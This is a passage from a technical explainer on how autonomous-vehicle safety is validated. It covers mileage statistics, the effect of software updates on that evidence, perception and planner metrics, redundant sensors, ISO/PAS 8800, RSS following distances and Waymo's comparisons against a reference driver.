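Liu and colleagues use a human rate of 3.00 crashes per million miles, from Michigan data. Dividing 3 by 0.000003 gives one million crash-free miles. The same calculation for a limit of one death per 100 million miles gives 300 million miles. Kalra and Paddock used the 2013 US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and got 275 million. They calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Waymo's whole fleet had driven 220.6 million miles without a human driver by March 2026.

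The software engineer Derek Jones, in the exchange with Strigini, objected to the small fleet and proposed 100,000 cars, each driving an hour a day on 250 days a year, which would cover 275 million miles in less than six months. Strigini replied that Kalra and Paddock were asking how to prove a car safe before allowing it on the roads in large numbers. A fleet of 100,000 would gather the evidence quickly, but it would also expose the public to cars that had not yet been shown to be safe.

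The distance needed also depends on the target. Showing that Car B is better than the average driver in the table would take 250 million death-free miles, and showing that it matches careful drivers would take 600 million. Showing that pedestrians and cyclists are no worse off would take 1.5 billion, because their deaths are rarer.

### Once crashes occur

A good car will probably fail the crash-free test. If its true rate is half the human rate, it can expect 1.5 crashes in a million miles, and its chance of having none is only 22%. The maker then has to drive further. With one crash on the record, the calculation uses the chance of seeing one crash or none, which is exp(−rn)(1 + rn), and that falls to 5% when rn is 4.74. The same method works for larger counts:

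| Crashes or deaths so far | rn needed | Miles to show under 3 crashes per million | Miles to show under 1 death per 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 1.0 million | 300 million |
| 1 | 4.74 | 1.6 million | 474 million |
| 2 | 6.30 | 2.1 million | 630 million |
| 5 | 10.51 | 3.5 million | 1.05 billion |
| 10 | 16.96 | 5.7 million | 1.7 billion |

The maker must fix the test distance before starting. Suppose it plans a million miles, has a crash and extends the test to 1.6 million. A car whose crash rate is exactly at the limit can now pass with no crashes in the first million miles or with one crash in 1.6 million, so its chance of passing rises from 5% to 7.6%. Further extensions raise it again, so a tester should ask when the maker chose its stopping point.

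Claims of being "20% better than humans" need far more driving, because the test has to distinguish two similar rates. Take a car that truly has 2.4 crashes per million miles against the human 3.0. Kalra and Paddock's formula for the miles is

n = λ × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (h − λ))²

where λ is the car's rate and h the human rate. The 1.645 sets 95% confidence, and the 0.842 gives the car an 80% chance of passing if it really is that good. The result is about 41 million miles. Over that distance human drivers would have about 124 crashes and the car about 99, and the car passes if it has 106 or fewer. For deaths, using the 2013 rate, Kalra and Paddock get 11 billion miles, or 5 billion if the maker accepts a 50% chance that a car this good will fail. At 5% better, the figure is 215 billion. A car that crashes half as often as people needs only about 6.5 million miles to show that it crashes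 less.

Even 41 million miles would show only that the car's crash rate is below the human rate. To show that it is at least 20% below, the maker would have to set the limit at 2.4 crashes per million miles, and no number of miles could reliably prove that a car whose true rate is exactly 2.4 meets that limit.

These figures also assume that the human rate is known, which Kalra and Paddock give reasons to doubt. People don't report many minor crashes, and US deaths per 100 million miles fell from 1.73 in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. If police record only half of all crashes, the true human rate in the example is 6 per million, and a car with a rate of 4 looks worse than people even though it is better.

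### What a software update does to the miles

The rule assumes that the rate stays constant, but a software update can change it. Miles driven before Waymo changed its prediction software could not have revealed that the change would lead cars to start moving beside stopped school buses. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) accepts miles as evidence only for the software version that drove them. It adds that older data probably can't support claims about learned components, because nobody can explain the models well enough.

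On that view, a maker that updates its software often can never support some safety claims. If a fleet the size of Waymo's drives 150 miles per car per day, it covers about 20 million miles a month. With monthly updates, each version would drive enough to support a claim about crashes in general, but only about a fifteenth of the death-free miles needed for a claim about deaths.

One argument for still counting miles driven before a software update is that the update may not change everything. If it leaves alone a simple emergency-braking system that stops the car when the main software errs, the car's overall failure rate may hardly change. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) offer this as a first approximation in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, but warn that new driving software may make different mistakes, which the old backup may not catch.

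Zhao and colleagues also calculate how much evidence older miles provide. Their method, conservative Bayesian inference, starts from a few beliefs that an assessor can defend and assumes the worst about everything else. Suppose design reviews and other checks make an assessor 90% confident, before any road testing, that a car is 100 times safer than human drivers. In the worst case, the remaining 10% is the probability that the car is barely worse than human drivers. Each mile without a death lowers that probability, which falls to 5% after 69 million miles, a quarter of Kalra and Paddock's 275 million. An assessor who starts only 10% confident needs 476 million miles.

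Suppose the maker replaces version A, which has driven those 69 million miles, with version B. If the assessor is certain that B is no worse than A, B needs no new miles. If the assessor is 99% confident of this, B needs about 19 million death-free miles, and at 80% it needs about 170 million. That is more than A's 69 million because the assessor no longer starts with a belief that B is very safe, only that it is no worse than A. Beyond a certain point, driving A further increases the number of miles B needs, because the extra miles make it more likely that A is excellent but don't rule out that A is excellent and B is mediocre.

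The calculation therefore depends mostly on how confident the assessor is that the update did no harm. The assessor can't get that confidence from the old miles and has to compare the two versions directly. A claim of 99% confidence deserves suspicion, since Waymo presumably also believed its school-bus update was no worse than the previous version.

Old evidence can be worth little when driving conditions change, even if the software stays the same. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) considers a car that moves from winter to summer driving and an assessor who is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous. In this example, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios replace only about 120 summer ones, and each additional winter scenario adds less. The paper leaves software updates to future work.

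Favarò and colleagues explain that Waymo also uses past collisions and near-collisions, including simulated versions of them, to predict a new release's crash rate. Waymo tests the new software in situations the old software met, so it isn't relying on the old version's clean record. The weakness is that an update may lead the car into situations the old version never encountered.

Makers can also limit harm while new evidence builds up. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes staged deployment, in which a maker exposes few people at first and expands as safe driving accumulates. Suppose an update makes a car crash ten times as often as human drivers, or 30 times per million miles. A hundred cars each driving 150 miles a day would cover 105,000 miles in a week, with about a 4% chance of no crashes. If the update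 made the cars crash only 20% more often than human drivers, they would probably get through that week without a crash.

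## Validating perception

Even a staged rollout tests new software on the public, so a maker should first test each component separately to find as many errors as it can. For perception, this means comparing the system's object list with hand-labelled recordings. The two always differ somewhere, and whether a difference is dangerous depends on what information the planner needs and how soon it needs it.

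### From stopping distance to a miss rate

A car travelling at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) that takes half a second to react covers 7.5 metres before the brakes act. If it brakes at 6 metres per second squared, it needs another 18.75 metres to stop, or 26.25 metres in total. If a parked van hides a person in the lane until the car is 40 metres away, the perception system has 13.75 metres, or 0.92 seconds, to confirm that the person is there. A lidar that scans ten times a second gets about nine scans in that time. On a wet road where the car can brake at only 4 metres per second squared, it needs 35.6 metres to stop and the lidar gets about three scans, each probably worse because of the rain.

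The planner also needs an accurate distance, and overestimating it is much worse than underestimating it. Suppose the planner brakes as late as it can. If the box is 2 metres beyond the real person, the car hits the person at 4.9 metres per second, about 18 km/h. If the box is 2 metres too near, the car stops 2 metres early.

The safety target determines how many obstacles the system may miss altogether. If missed obstacles may account for a tenth of the human rate of 3 crashes per million miles, they may cause 0.3 crashes per million miles. A car that must brake for an obstacle once every 100 miles has 10,000 such encounters in that distance, so it may miss 3 in 100,000. (The tenth and the encounter rate are invented for this example.) By the rule in the previous section, showing this with 95% confidence takes 100,000 encounters without a miss.

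### Why the standard score can mislead

Researchers mostly rank detectors by mean average precision (mAP), which isn't based on any such limit. To calculate it, software sorts a detector's boxes by confidence and lowers the acceptance threshold step by step. At each step it calculates precision, the share of accepted boxes that match a real object, and the detection rate, the share of real objects with a matching box. Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against detection rate, and mAP is its mean over object types. A perfect detector scores 1.

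Benchmarks differ on what counts as a match. Some require the predicted and labelled boxes to overlap by 70%. NuScenes, a widely used collection of recorded city drives, requires their centres to be close and averages the results over several distance limits starting at half a metre, as *GraphBEV++* (2026) describes. The nuScenes Detection Score (NDS) gives half its weight to mAP and half to errors in position, size, heading, speed and attributes.

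Neither score accounts for where an object is relative to the car. Suppose a test set contains 1,000 pedestrians, and 50 of them are close and heading for the car's lane. Detector A finds 45 of those 50 and 755 of the rest, 800 in total. Detector B finds 40 of the 50 and 820 of the rest, 860 in total. If their false boxes are equally rare, B gets the higher average precision even though it misses twice as many of the pedestrians heading for the car's lane.

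Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection*, compared a model using only a car's lidar with one that added roadside lidar at a junction near Munich. For objects visible from the car, adding roadside lidar raised mean average precision (mAP) from 57.0% to 67.5%. Under a matching rule that penalises boxes placed too far from the car, the gain for the same models was only 0.7 points, from 55.1% to 55.8%. The roadside data removed several false detections but also led the model to place some objects slightly too far away.

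### Scores that weight errors by danger

The simplest alternative gives near objects more weight than distant ones. Liao and colleagues' score, NDS-USC, averages NDS with a measure of whether each box covers the whole object as seen from the car and lies no farther away than the object does. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) accounts for speed by scoring each error according to the braking it requires. At 15 metres per second, a stopped car 60 metres ahead requires braking at 1.9 metres per second squared, and one 15 metres ahead requires 7.5, which is more than the car in the example can deliver. The method scores phantoms (detected objects that aren't there) separately from misses, which is sensible because lowering the confidence threshold usually reduces misses but adds phantoms.

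Planner-centric scores compare the path the planner chooses from the detector's list of objects with the path it chooses from a perfect list. *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics* (2020) reports that when people were shown scenes in which such a score and the standard ones disagreed, they sided with the planner-centric score 79% of the time, though this result reflects human judgment rather than crash data.

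In *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (2023), Schreier, Renz and colleagues trained 16 lidar detectors, connected each to the same tracker and planner, and drove them along 36 busy urban routes in a closed-loop simulator, where the car's actions affect what happens next. They then measured how closely each score tracked the number of collisions. Liao and colleagues report a similar comparison from their own earlier work. In the table, 1 means a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 means none.

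| Score | Correlation with collisions, Schreier and colleagues | Correlation with collision rate, Liao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| mAP | 0.903 | 0.699 |
| NDS | 0.907 | 0.806 |
| mAP weighted towards near objects | 0.955 | not tested |
| Average difference between planned paths | 0.770 | not tested |
| NDS-USC | not tested | 0.925 |

Weighting by distance or by the direction of the error seems to help, but the evidence for any particular ranking of the scores is thin. With only 16 detectors, a correlation of 0.903 has a 95% interval of about 0.74 to 0.97, which overlaps heavily with the interval around 0.955. Eight of the 16 were half-trained versions of the other eight. A score that separates half-trained detectors from finished ones may not identify the safer of two good ones, which is the choice a maker faces. Liao and colleagues also designed the score that did best in their comparison.

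The planner-centric score did worst, which is surprising because it is the only one that takes driving into account. A likely reason is that averaging over all frames gives a minute of slight wobble in the path about the same weight as one missed pedestrian. Schreier and colleagues used a single planner, so the ranking might differ with another. Computing the scores took them about four minutes, while driving one detector round the routes took three days, so makers will keep using scores for everyday comparisons.

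More persuasive evidence comes from changing a model and measuring how its planned driving changes. Liao and colleagues retrained an end-to-end model to penalize errors at the near edge of an object more heavily. Averaged over ten training runs, the share of planned paths that led to a collision fell from 0.111% to 0.078%, while NDS fell from 52.4% to 51.5%. A manufacturer choosing by NDS would therefore have rejected the model with fewer planned collisions. However, the test used recorded drives, so other road users could not react to the car.

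Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2025), in *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, bypassed the detector and put errors directly into the object information that reaches the planner. They ran 18,356 simulated crossings of a junction without traffic lights, about half with errors. Missed objects multiplied the odds of a crash by 5.2, phantom objects by 2.2 and delayed information by 1.8. The error's location mattered just as much. Hiding or inventing the first car in the cross traffic multiplied the odds by 6.1, while doing so with the third car cut them to about a quarter. Rotating the whole scene 25 degrees to the right multiplied the odds by 7.2, but rotating it to the left had no significant effect.

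Errors injected with a probability of 1% or 5% did not significantly change the odds of a crash, but this result does not justify tolerating them. The simulated car already crashed in roughly 1 in 100 crossings without errors, and the interval for the odds ratio at the 5% setting runs from 0.64 to 1.53, so the data would still be consistent with a 50% increase in the odds.

### Frames and encounters

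All the standard scores count frames. Suppose a detector misses a pedestrian in 10% of scans. If the misses are random, the chance of missing the same person in all nine scans is 0.1 to the ninth power, or one in a billion. But other detectors have the same 10% rate:

| What the detector does | Miss rate per scan | Missed in all nine scans |
|---|---|---|
| Misses everyone equally often, at random | 10% | 1 in a billion |
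| Never finds 1 person in 100, and misses the others 9.1% of the time at random | 10% | 1 in 100 |
| Never finds 1 person in 10, and always finds the others | 10% | 1 in 10 |

Errors do persist like this on real roads, as when Uber's software misjudged the woman's path for most of the approach in Tempe.

Random misses also matter more than the one-in-a-billion chance of missing a person in all nine scans suggests, because trackers usually wait for several detections before reporting an object, to avoid false alarms. The tracker in Schreier and colleagues' experiment passed an object to the planner only after detections in four consecutive frames. With random misses at 10%, nine scans contain no run of four detections about 6% of the time, so the tracker would report roughly one person in 17 too late. Accepting any four detections out of the nine cuts this to about 6 in 100,000, which is still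 twice the limit worked out above. The confirmation rule can therefore matter as much as the detector, and mAP doesn't measure it. *Towards Stable 3D Object Detection* (2024) notes that detection scores ignore how boxes relate from one frame to the next, and that tracking scores mainly measure whether the software keeps each object's identity.

A better test counts each obstacle once. The system passes if it reports the obstacle in roughly the right place while the car still has time to stop. Nine scans of one pedestrian then count as one encounter instead of nine successes, which gives a much smaller but more accurate measure of the evidence.

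Proving directly that perception is safe enough would be very expensive. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021) estimates the labelling needed for a car that causes a tenth as many deaths as human drivers in Germany, if perception errors may account for half of the deaths the car causes. Even with only one camera frame counted for every 10 metres driven, the test would need 1.5 trillion frames and at least €1.16 trillion in labelling wages. Hardly anyone would attempt that, so makers look for ways to divide the safety target into smaller pieces.

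### Two sensors with a shared cause

The usual way to validate perception is to test two sensors separately. Suppose a camera detector and a lidar detector each miss 1 encounter in 10,000, more than three times the limit of 3 in 100,000. If their misses are independent, both fail together once in 100 million encounters. If 1% of the misses share a cause, such as dazzling light, the rate rises to about one in a million. Both rates meet the limit, but the second is a hundred times higher.

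Gottschalk and colleagues give the general formula:

joint miss rate ≈ ρp + p²

where p is the miss rate of each sensor and ρ is the correlation between their misses. With p at 0.0001 and ρ at 0.01, the first term is a hundred times larger than the second. Adding the second sensor then divides the misses by about 1/ρ, or 100, and making both sensors better doesn't improve that factor.

Pairs of neural networks that classified the same images had correlations between 0.57 and 0.74, far higher than 0.01. At 0.6, the two sensors in the example would both miss 6 encounters in 100,000, twice the limit, and the second sensor would remove less than half of the misses. These were small networks sorting tiny pictures of letters, animals and vehicles, so the numbers don't transfer to a camera and a lidar. The more useful finding is that training the two networks on separate data lowered the correlation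 from 0.71 to 0.58 on the letters, while changing the architecture made almost no difference. A maker that trains both detectors on the same recordings is probably losing some of the benefit of having two.

Gottschalk and colleagues calculate that proving a low correlation between the errors of redundant channels takes about as much data as testing the combined system directly. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) accepts separate targets for redundant channels only after an analysis of their independence, or with a statistical model that allows for dependent errors. The argument for independence therefore has to come partly from physics and design, such as the fact that darkness affects a camera but not a lidar. Khan and colleagues warn that attackers can also deliberately create a shared cause of errors.

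The formula also assumes that the car brakes when either sensor reports the person. If the fusion software requires both to agree, the car fails to brake when either sensor misses the person, and the combined miss rate rises to about 2 in 10,000. Two sensors would then miss people more often than one sensor alone, but they would produce fewer phantom detections.

Tian, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems*, tested whether the sensors in Baidu's Apollo software back each other up. For each of 24 natural faults, they simulated 100 scenarios with and without the fault and counted those in which only the faulty car crashed, broke a speed limit, ran a red light, blocked other traffic or failed to arrive. Slightly misaligning the camera caused such a violation in fewer than 1 scenario in 100, because lidar compensated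 for it. Misaligning the lidar caused violations in 95 of 100. Camera faults caused violations in an average of 0.2 (mist) to 34 (broken lens) scenarios per 100, and lidar faults in 51 to 95.

In Apollo, the lidar could compensate for camera faults, but the camera mostly could not compensate for lidar faults. Strong light degraded both sensors at once, and violations rose significantly. A search algorithm looked for the fault settings that caused the most trouble, so the figure of 95 is not a failure rate for ordinary driving. The faults seem realistic, since the researchers reproduced more than 60% of the violations on a real vehicle.

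### Weather, rare objects and confidence

Testers can run the same kind of experiment on their own recordings. Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026), in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, released 94 software routines that damage camera, lidar and radar data at four levels of severity. The routines cover hardware, weather, calibration and software faults, and combinations of them. The researchers note that public datasets for bad conditions concentrate on weather, so a detector can do well on them without having been tested against a slowly drifting sensor mount. They show example images but no detector results, so their work doesn't yet show which faults matter most. Papers that use nuScenes-C, a version of nuScenes with artificial corruptions, still report mAP and NDS. A tester would learn more by finding the severity at which the encounter miss rate crosses its limit,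 and could then set the ODD's weather limits below that severity.

Good coverage means enough encounters in each combination of conditions. Four distance bands, three kinds of lighting, four kinds of weather and ten object types make 480 combinations. Showing that the miss rate is below 1% takes about 300 encounters without a miss in each combination, or 144,000 in total. A 1% limit is still far weaker than 3 in 100,000.

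Ordinary driving yields too few examples of rare combinations. If a person pushing a loaded bicycle makes up 1 encounter in 100,000, a million labelled encounters contain about ten. Detecting all ten shows only, with 95% confidence, that the miss rate for such people is below 26%. Testers have to search fleet recordings for more examples, stage them on a track or simulate them, and then weight the results by how often each type occurs on the road. They can't do this for an object nobody has thought of, which is one reason to keep a check that detects any solid obstacle, whatever its label.

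Confidence scores also need testing, because thresholds depend on them. A detector is well calibrated if about 90% of its boxes with a confidence of 0.9 are right, and likewise at other confidence levels. Testers group boxes by confidence and compare each group's average confidence with the share of its boxes that match real objects. Good calibration overall can hide poor calibration in some conditions. If 840 of 900 boxes with a confidence of 0.9 are right in clear weather and 60 of 100 are right in rain, the total is exactly 90%, but the detector is badly overconfident in rain. Calibration tests also can't detect a missed person, because without a box there is no score to check.

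### What ISO/PAS 8800 asks of learned components

The functional safety standard, ISO 26262, and its companion, ISO 21448, do not explicitly mention deep neural networks, according to *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (2026). ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), extends both to components that use AI. Under it, a maker must derive safety requirements for the component, then manage the data as carefully as the code, with requirements, design, verification, safety analysis and maintenance for each dataset. The maker must then test the component alone and inside the larger system, analyse the causes of its errors, monitor it in use, and assemble the evidence into an argument that it is safe.

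The document sets no pass mark because, ISO explains, applications vary too much and the technology changes too quickly for detailed requirements on how to reach an acceptably low risk. That is reasonable, but it leaves the hardest step to the maker. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) objects that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes the vehicle's risk limit has already been broken down into error rates for the component, which is not the case for Level 3 systems. The calculation at the start of this section, from crashes per million miles to misses per 100,000 encounters, is a crude version of that step.

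Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues at the chipmaker Qualcomm give an example of the derivation in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026). They consider a driver-assistance feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways. Its perception module might mistake a nearby road for the motorway and offer the feature there. Under ISO 26262, this hazard scores 2 each for severity, exposure and controllability, so it needs only ordinary quality management. They argue that it still needs a full safety analysis because it can occur without any component failing.

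The example requirements include correctly deciding whether the car is on a permitted road at least 99% of the time, with accuracy varying by no more than 2 percentage points between urban, suburban and rural areas. Accuracy must fall by less than 1% when satellite positioning is off by 5 metres. If confidence drops below 0.80, the system must alert the driver and start slowing the car within 100 milliseconds.

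These requirements are much easier to test than "robust perception", but one of them still partly measures accuracy frame by frame. It requires 99% accuracy and also allows no more than one false decision in ten hours. A module that decides five times a second makes 180,000 decisions in ten hours, so 99% accuracy would permit 1,800 wrong ones. The second condition is much stricter, and a tester who checked only the first could pass a module that was wrong for six consecutive minutes.

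ISO/PAS 8800 also calls for re-approval when a maker changes the component, before the new version goes on the road, as Abbaspour and colleagues explain. For a retrained detector, that means repeating the encounter tests on recordings not used in its training. Some of those recordings have to be new each time, because engineers who keep reusing one test set will gradually tune the detector to it.

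## Validating prediction and planning

A car that detects every object correctly can still mispredict how those objects will move or choose the wrong path. In a modular car, testers isolate these errors by replacing the perception system's output with hand-labelled objects from recordings.

Predictions can be scored against recordings, which show what each person did next, but a good average can hide dangerous forecasts, as it can with a detector's confidence scores. Suppose 990 of 1,000 pedestrians stay on the pavement and 10 step out. Software that forecasts "stays" for everyone is right 99% of the time but wrong about all 10 people the car must brake for. Pedestrians also react to the car. If the driver slowed and a woman crossed, the recording doesn't show what she would have done if the car had kept its speed. This problem is worse for planning.

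### Open loop and closed loop

In an open-loop test, the planner proposes a path for a recorded scene, but the car never follows it. Software compares this path with the one the human driver took. The usual score, average displacement error, is the mean distance between the two paths at matching moments over the next few seconds.

A planner that crashes can get a better score for final position than one that stops safely, because a small distance can be the difference between stopping and crashing. Suppose the human driver stopped 1 metre behind a queue. Planner A stops 3 metres behind the queue, which is 2 metres from the human's position. Planner B goes 1.2 metres past the human's position and hits the last car. B gets the better score because it finishes closer to where the human stopped.

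Errors also can't build up in an open-loop test. If a planner drifts 0.2 metres to the left every four seconds, the error in a four-second test never exceeds 0.2 metres, because each test starts from the human's position in the middle of the lane. In a closed-loop test the car follows its own path, and unless the planner corrects the drift, a car 1.9 metres wide in a 3.5-metre lane reaches the lane line after 16 seconds.

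*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares published results for planners tested in both open and closed loop. The closed-loop scores came from Bench2Drive, a set of 220 short routes in the CARLA simulator, where other road users react to the car. Of seven planners, UniAD had the smallest path error (0.73 metres) but the second-worst driving score (37.7 out of 100). Hydra-NeXt had an error of 0.92 metres and the best driving score, 65.9. The paper reports a rank correlation of −0.36 between path error and driving score, where −1 would mean that a smaller error always went with better driving. The seven pairs of numbers it lists give a weaker correlation of about −0.14. The paper also describes earlier work in which a simple network matched the best open-loop results on nuScenes using only the car's own speed and acceleration, with no information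 about the road or anyone on it.

NAVSIM, a newer open-loop benchmark, moves the car along its proposed path for four seconds while everyone else repeats their recorded movements. Software then scores collisions, leaving the road, near misses, comfort and progress. Eight planners had results on both benchmarks:

| Planner | NAVSIM score | NAVSIM rank | Bench2Drive driving score | Bench2Drive rank |
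|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveSuprim | 93.5 | 1 | 83.0 | 2 |
| SparseDriveV2 | 92.0 | 2 | 89.2 | 1 |
| SafeDrive | 91.6 | 3 | 66.8 | 5 |
| VADv2 | 89.3 | 4 | 76.2 | 3 |
| Hydra-NeXt | 88.6 | 5 | 73.9 | 4 |
| WoTE | 88.3 | 6 | 61.7 | 6 |
| Hydra-MDP | 86.5 | 7 | 60.0 | 7 |
| UniAD | 83.4 | 8 | 45.8 | 8 |

The rank correlation is 0.90, far better than for path error, though eight planners is a small sample and the same planner's driving score can vary by about 5 points between runs. SafeDrive is the main exception. It had the best NAVSIM results for avoiding collisions and near misses and for staying on the road, yet it came fifth in closed loop. Wang and colleagues attribute this to Bench2Drive's penalties for slow driving. That explanation is doubtful because they say the scoring version they used counts slow driving separately. Another possible reason is that other drivers in NAVSIM can't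 react, so a car that cuts in front of another isn't penalised if the other driver carries on as recorded, and a car that hesitates never causes a jam.

The closed-loop ranking isn't a safety ranking either. Bench2Drive multiplies the share of the route completed by a penalty for each infraction, which is 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian. A car that finishes the route but hits a pedestrian therefore scores 50, the same as a car that stops halfway without any infractions, so testers should look at collisions separately. *Comfortably Stuck* (2026) also questions the benchmark's comfort check, which came from open-loop testing and may not measure the same thing in closed loop, where a stuck car, for example, gives a very smooth ride.

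*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) recommends at least one test on real recordings and one closed-loop test with reactive traffic. That seems right, since recordings contain real sensor data and behaviour, but only closed-loop tests show the consequences of the car's own mistakes. Open-loop scores are probably most useful for comparing versions of one planner. Wang and colleagues cite Waymo research in which open-loop error and closed-loop failures followed a consistent curve within one family of models, but not across different designs.

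### A formula for safe distance

Neither benchmark defines how much room a car should leave. Shai Shalev-Shwartz and two colleagues at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems, proposed a definition called responsibility-sensitive safety (RSS) in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). Each RSS rule pairs a condition, such as a minimum gap, with a "proper response", what the car must do when the condition is about to fail.

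For following another car, the rule supposes that the car in front brakes as hard as it can. The car behind spends its response time still accelerating and then brakes more gently. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, give the minimum gap as

d = vᵣρ + ½aρ² + (vᵣ + aρ)² / 2bᵣ − v_f² / 2b_f

where vᵣ and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the rear car's response time, a is its acceleration during that time, and bᵣ and b_f are the braking rates of the rear and front cars. If the result is negative, the minimum gap is zero.

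If one car follows another at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) and accelerates at 2 metres per second squared during a response time of 0.5 seconds, it covers 10.25 metres in that time and reaches 21 metres per second. It then brakes at 4 metres per second squared and needs another 55.1 metres to stop. The front car brakes at 8 metres per second squared and stops in 25 metres. The minimum gap is 10.25 + 55.1 − 25, or 40.4 metres, which is about two seconds of driving at 20 metres per second.

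Within its assumptions the rule is solid. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) reports a proof, built with theorem-proving software, that cars obeying the lengthwise RSS rules don't collide. The main objection is that the answer depends heavily on braking rates that nobody knows exactly. Here is the same calculation with other values:

| Rear car's braking (m/s²) | Front car's braking (m/s²) | Minimum gap (metres) |
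|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 12.8 |
| 6 | 8 | 22.0 |
| 4 | 6 | 32.0 |
| 4 | 8 | 40.4 |
| 4 | 10 | 45.4 |
| 3 | 8 | 58.8 |
| 2 | 8 | 95.5 |

Koopman and colleagues point out that braking varies with the road surface, slope, curves, tyres and brake wear, and that a car can't measure most of this for the vehicle ahead. Suppose the rear car keeps the 40.4-metre gap but can brake at only 3 metres per second squared on a wet road. If the front car brakes at 8, the rear car hits it at 10.5 metres per second, or 38 km/h. Assuming the worst about everything would prevent this, but would make the gap so long that few people would want to use the car.

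Authors also disagree about what the rear car's braking rate means. Koopman and colleagues treat it as the least braking the car can achieve, while *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) treats it as the hardest braking that is still comfortable. Under the second meaning, the car can brake harder than this rate on a dry road but may not reach it on ice, so a tester should ask which meaning the maker used.

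Koopman and colleagues found an error in the formula too. It compares only where the two cars stop, so it misses collisions that happen before then. If the rear car brakes at 8 m/s² and the front car at 4 m/s², the formula gives a minimum gap of zero. But the gap shrinks by 1.9 metres before the rear car's stronger braking starts to widen it. Their corrected version includes this case.

Supporters reply that every driver makes such assumptions. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) argues that people following a car expect it to brake like an ordinary car, not a racing car, and that RSS values can be adjusted to local expectations. A regulator can also dispute a written figure of 8 metres per second squared much more easily than a distance that a neural network has learned.

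The engineering body IEEE took up this idea in its standard IEEE 2846 (2022), which sets out the minimum assumptions a safety model must consider about the foreseeable behaviour of other road users. IEEE's working group has since published separate guidance on how to choose and validate values for these assumptions. The guidance states that the standard doesn't cover perception and prediction errors or guarantee that the whole system is safe. The standard makes it harder for a manufacturer to leave out an assumption, but the manufacturer can still choose a poor value for it.

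Koopman and colleagues suggest dividing the ODD into small regions, such as dry flat roads and wet ones, with strict limits on braking in each. The proof then holds within each region, and the remaining risk is that the car misjudges which region it is in. With the values in the table, the gap might be 22 metres on a dry road and 58.8 metres on a wet one. A car that kept the dry gap on the wet road could hit the car in front at more than 50 km/h, so testers need to measure how often the car misjudges its region.

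### Comparison with an attentive human

Another driver can still endanger a car that keeps its distance, for example by running a red light. A reference-driver test puts the car in an emergency that someone else caused and requires it to do at least as well as a model of an attentive human. Waymo's model, mentioned earlier, is NIEON, short for "non-impaired, eyes on the conflict". Its response time is based on recordings of real drivers and depends on how quickly the danger becomes apparent. It then brakes at up to 8.3 metres per second squared, with or without swerving.

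Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2026) tested Waymo's system against this model in *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*. Of the 107 fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, between 2008 and 2017, they simulated the 72 that could be reconstructed and that fitted the system's ODD and vehicle type. When Waymo's system replaced the driver who had caused the crash, it avoided every collision. In the 39 simulations where it replaced the other driver, it avoided 20 crashes without urgent action, and another vehicle hit it from behind in three.

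That left 16 emergencies for the comparison. Waymo's system prevented 12 crashes and removed 93% of the serious injury risk, while NIEON prevented 10 and removed 84%. All the remaining crashes involved someone turning left across the car's path, and Waymo's system did better mainly because it reacted earlier.

A difference of two crashes is weak evidence. If Waymo's system and NIEON were equally good, both of those cases would favour Waymo one time in four. The injury results are more convincing, since Waymo's system had the lower injury risk in all six cases where NIEON crashed. But Waymo's own staff ran the study. SAE published it in April 2026, but the manuscript and the tested software date from about 2022. Scanlon and colleagues also acknowledge that the simulations left out most surrounding traffic and any failures of the system's modules. The study used only crashes that humans had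 caused, so it can't reveal mistakes that only software makes, like driving past a stopped school bus.

The most important limit of the NIEON comparison is that the model starts from the speed and position that Waymo's system had already chosen. Suppose a car passes a parked van at 15 metres per second and a child runs out 20 metres ahead. Neither the car nor the model can stop in time, so the car does as well as the model. A careful driver might have slowed to 8 metres per second before reaching the van, and could then have stopped in about 13 metres, even with a one-second reaction time. Because the comparison only tests how well the car handles an emergency, a separate test is needed to check whether it drove sensibly beforehand.

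Waymo uses the same model to test new software before release. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes the pass rule. Waymo groups scenarios by type of conflict and by who else is involved. The system must have no more collisions and no more serious-injury events than the reference driver in each group, in all vehicle scenarios combined, and in all pedestrian and cyclist scenarios combined. The reference driver reacts faster in the pedestrian and cyclist scenarios, so the standard there is stricter.

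Grouping the scenarios prevents good results with cars from hiding bad results with cyclists, but it can still hide failures within a group. If the reference driver crashes in 40 of 200 scenarios and the autonomous vehicle in 38, the vehicle passes, even if the reference driver avoided 10 of those 38 crashes. A tester should ask for a list of those 10. Waymo also doesn't weight the scenarios by how often they happen, so the results aren't a crash rate. Estimating one requires the simulations described later. The choice of scenarios also matters, and the next section covers it.

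### Testing the planner's code

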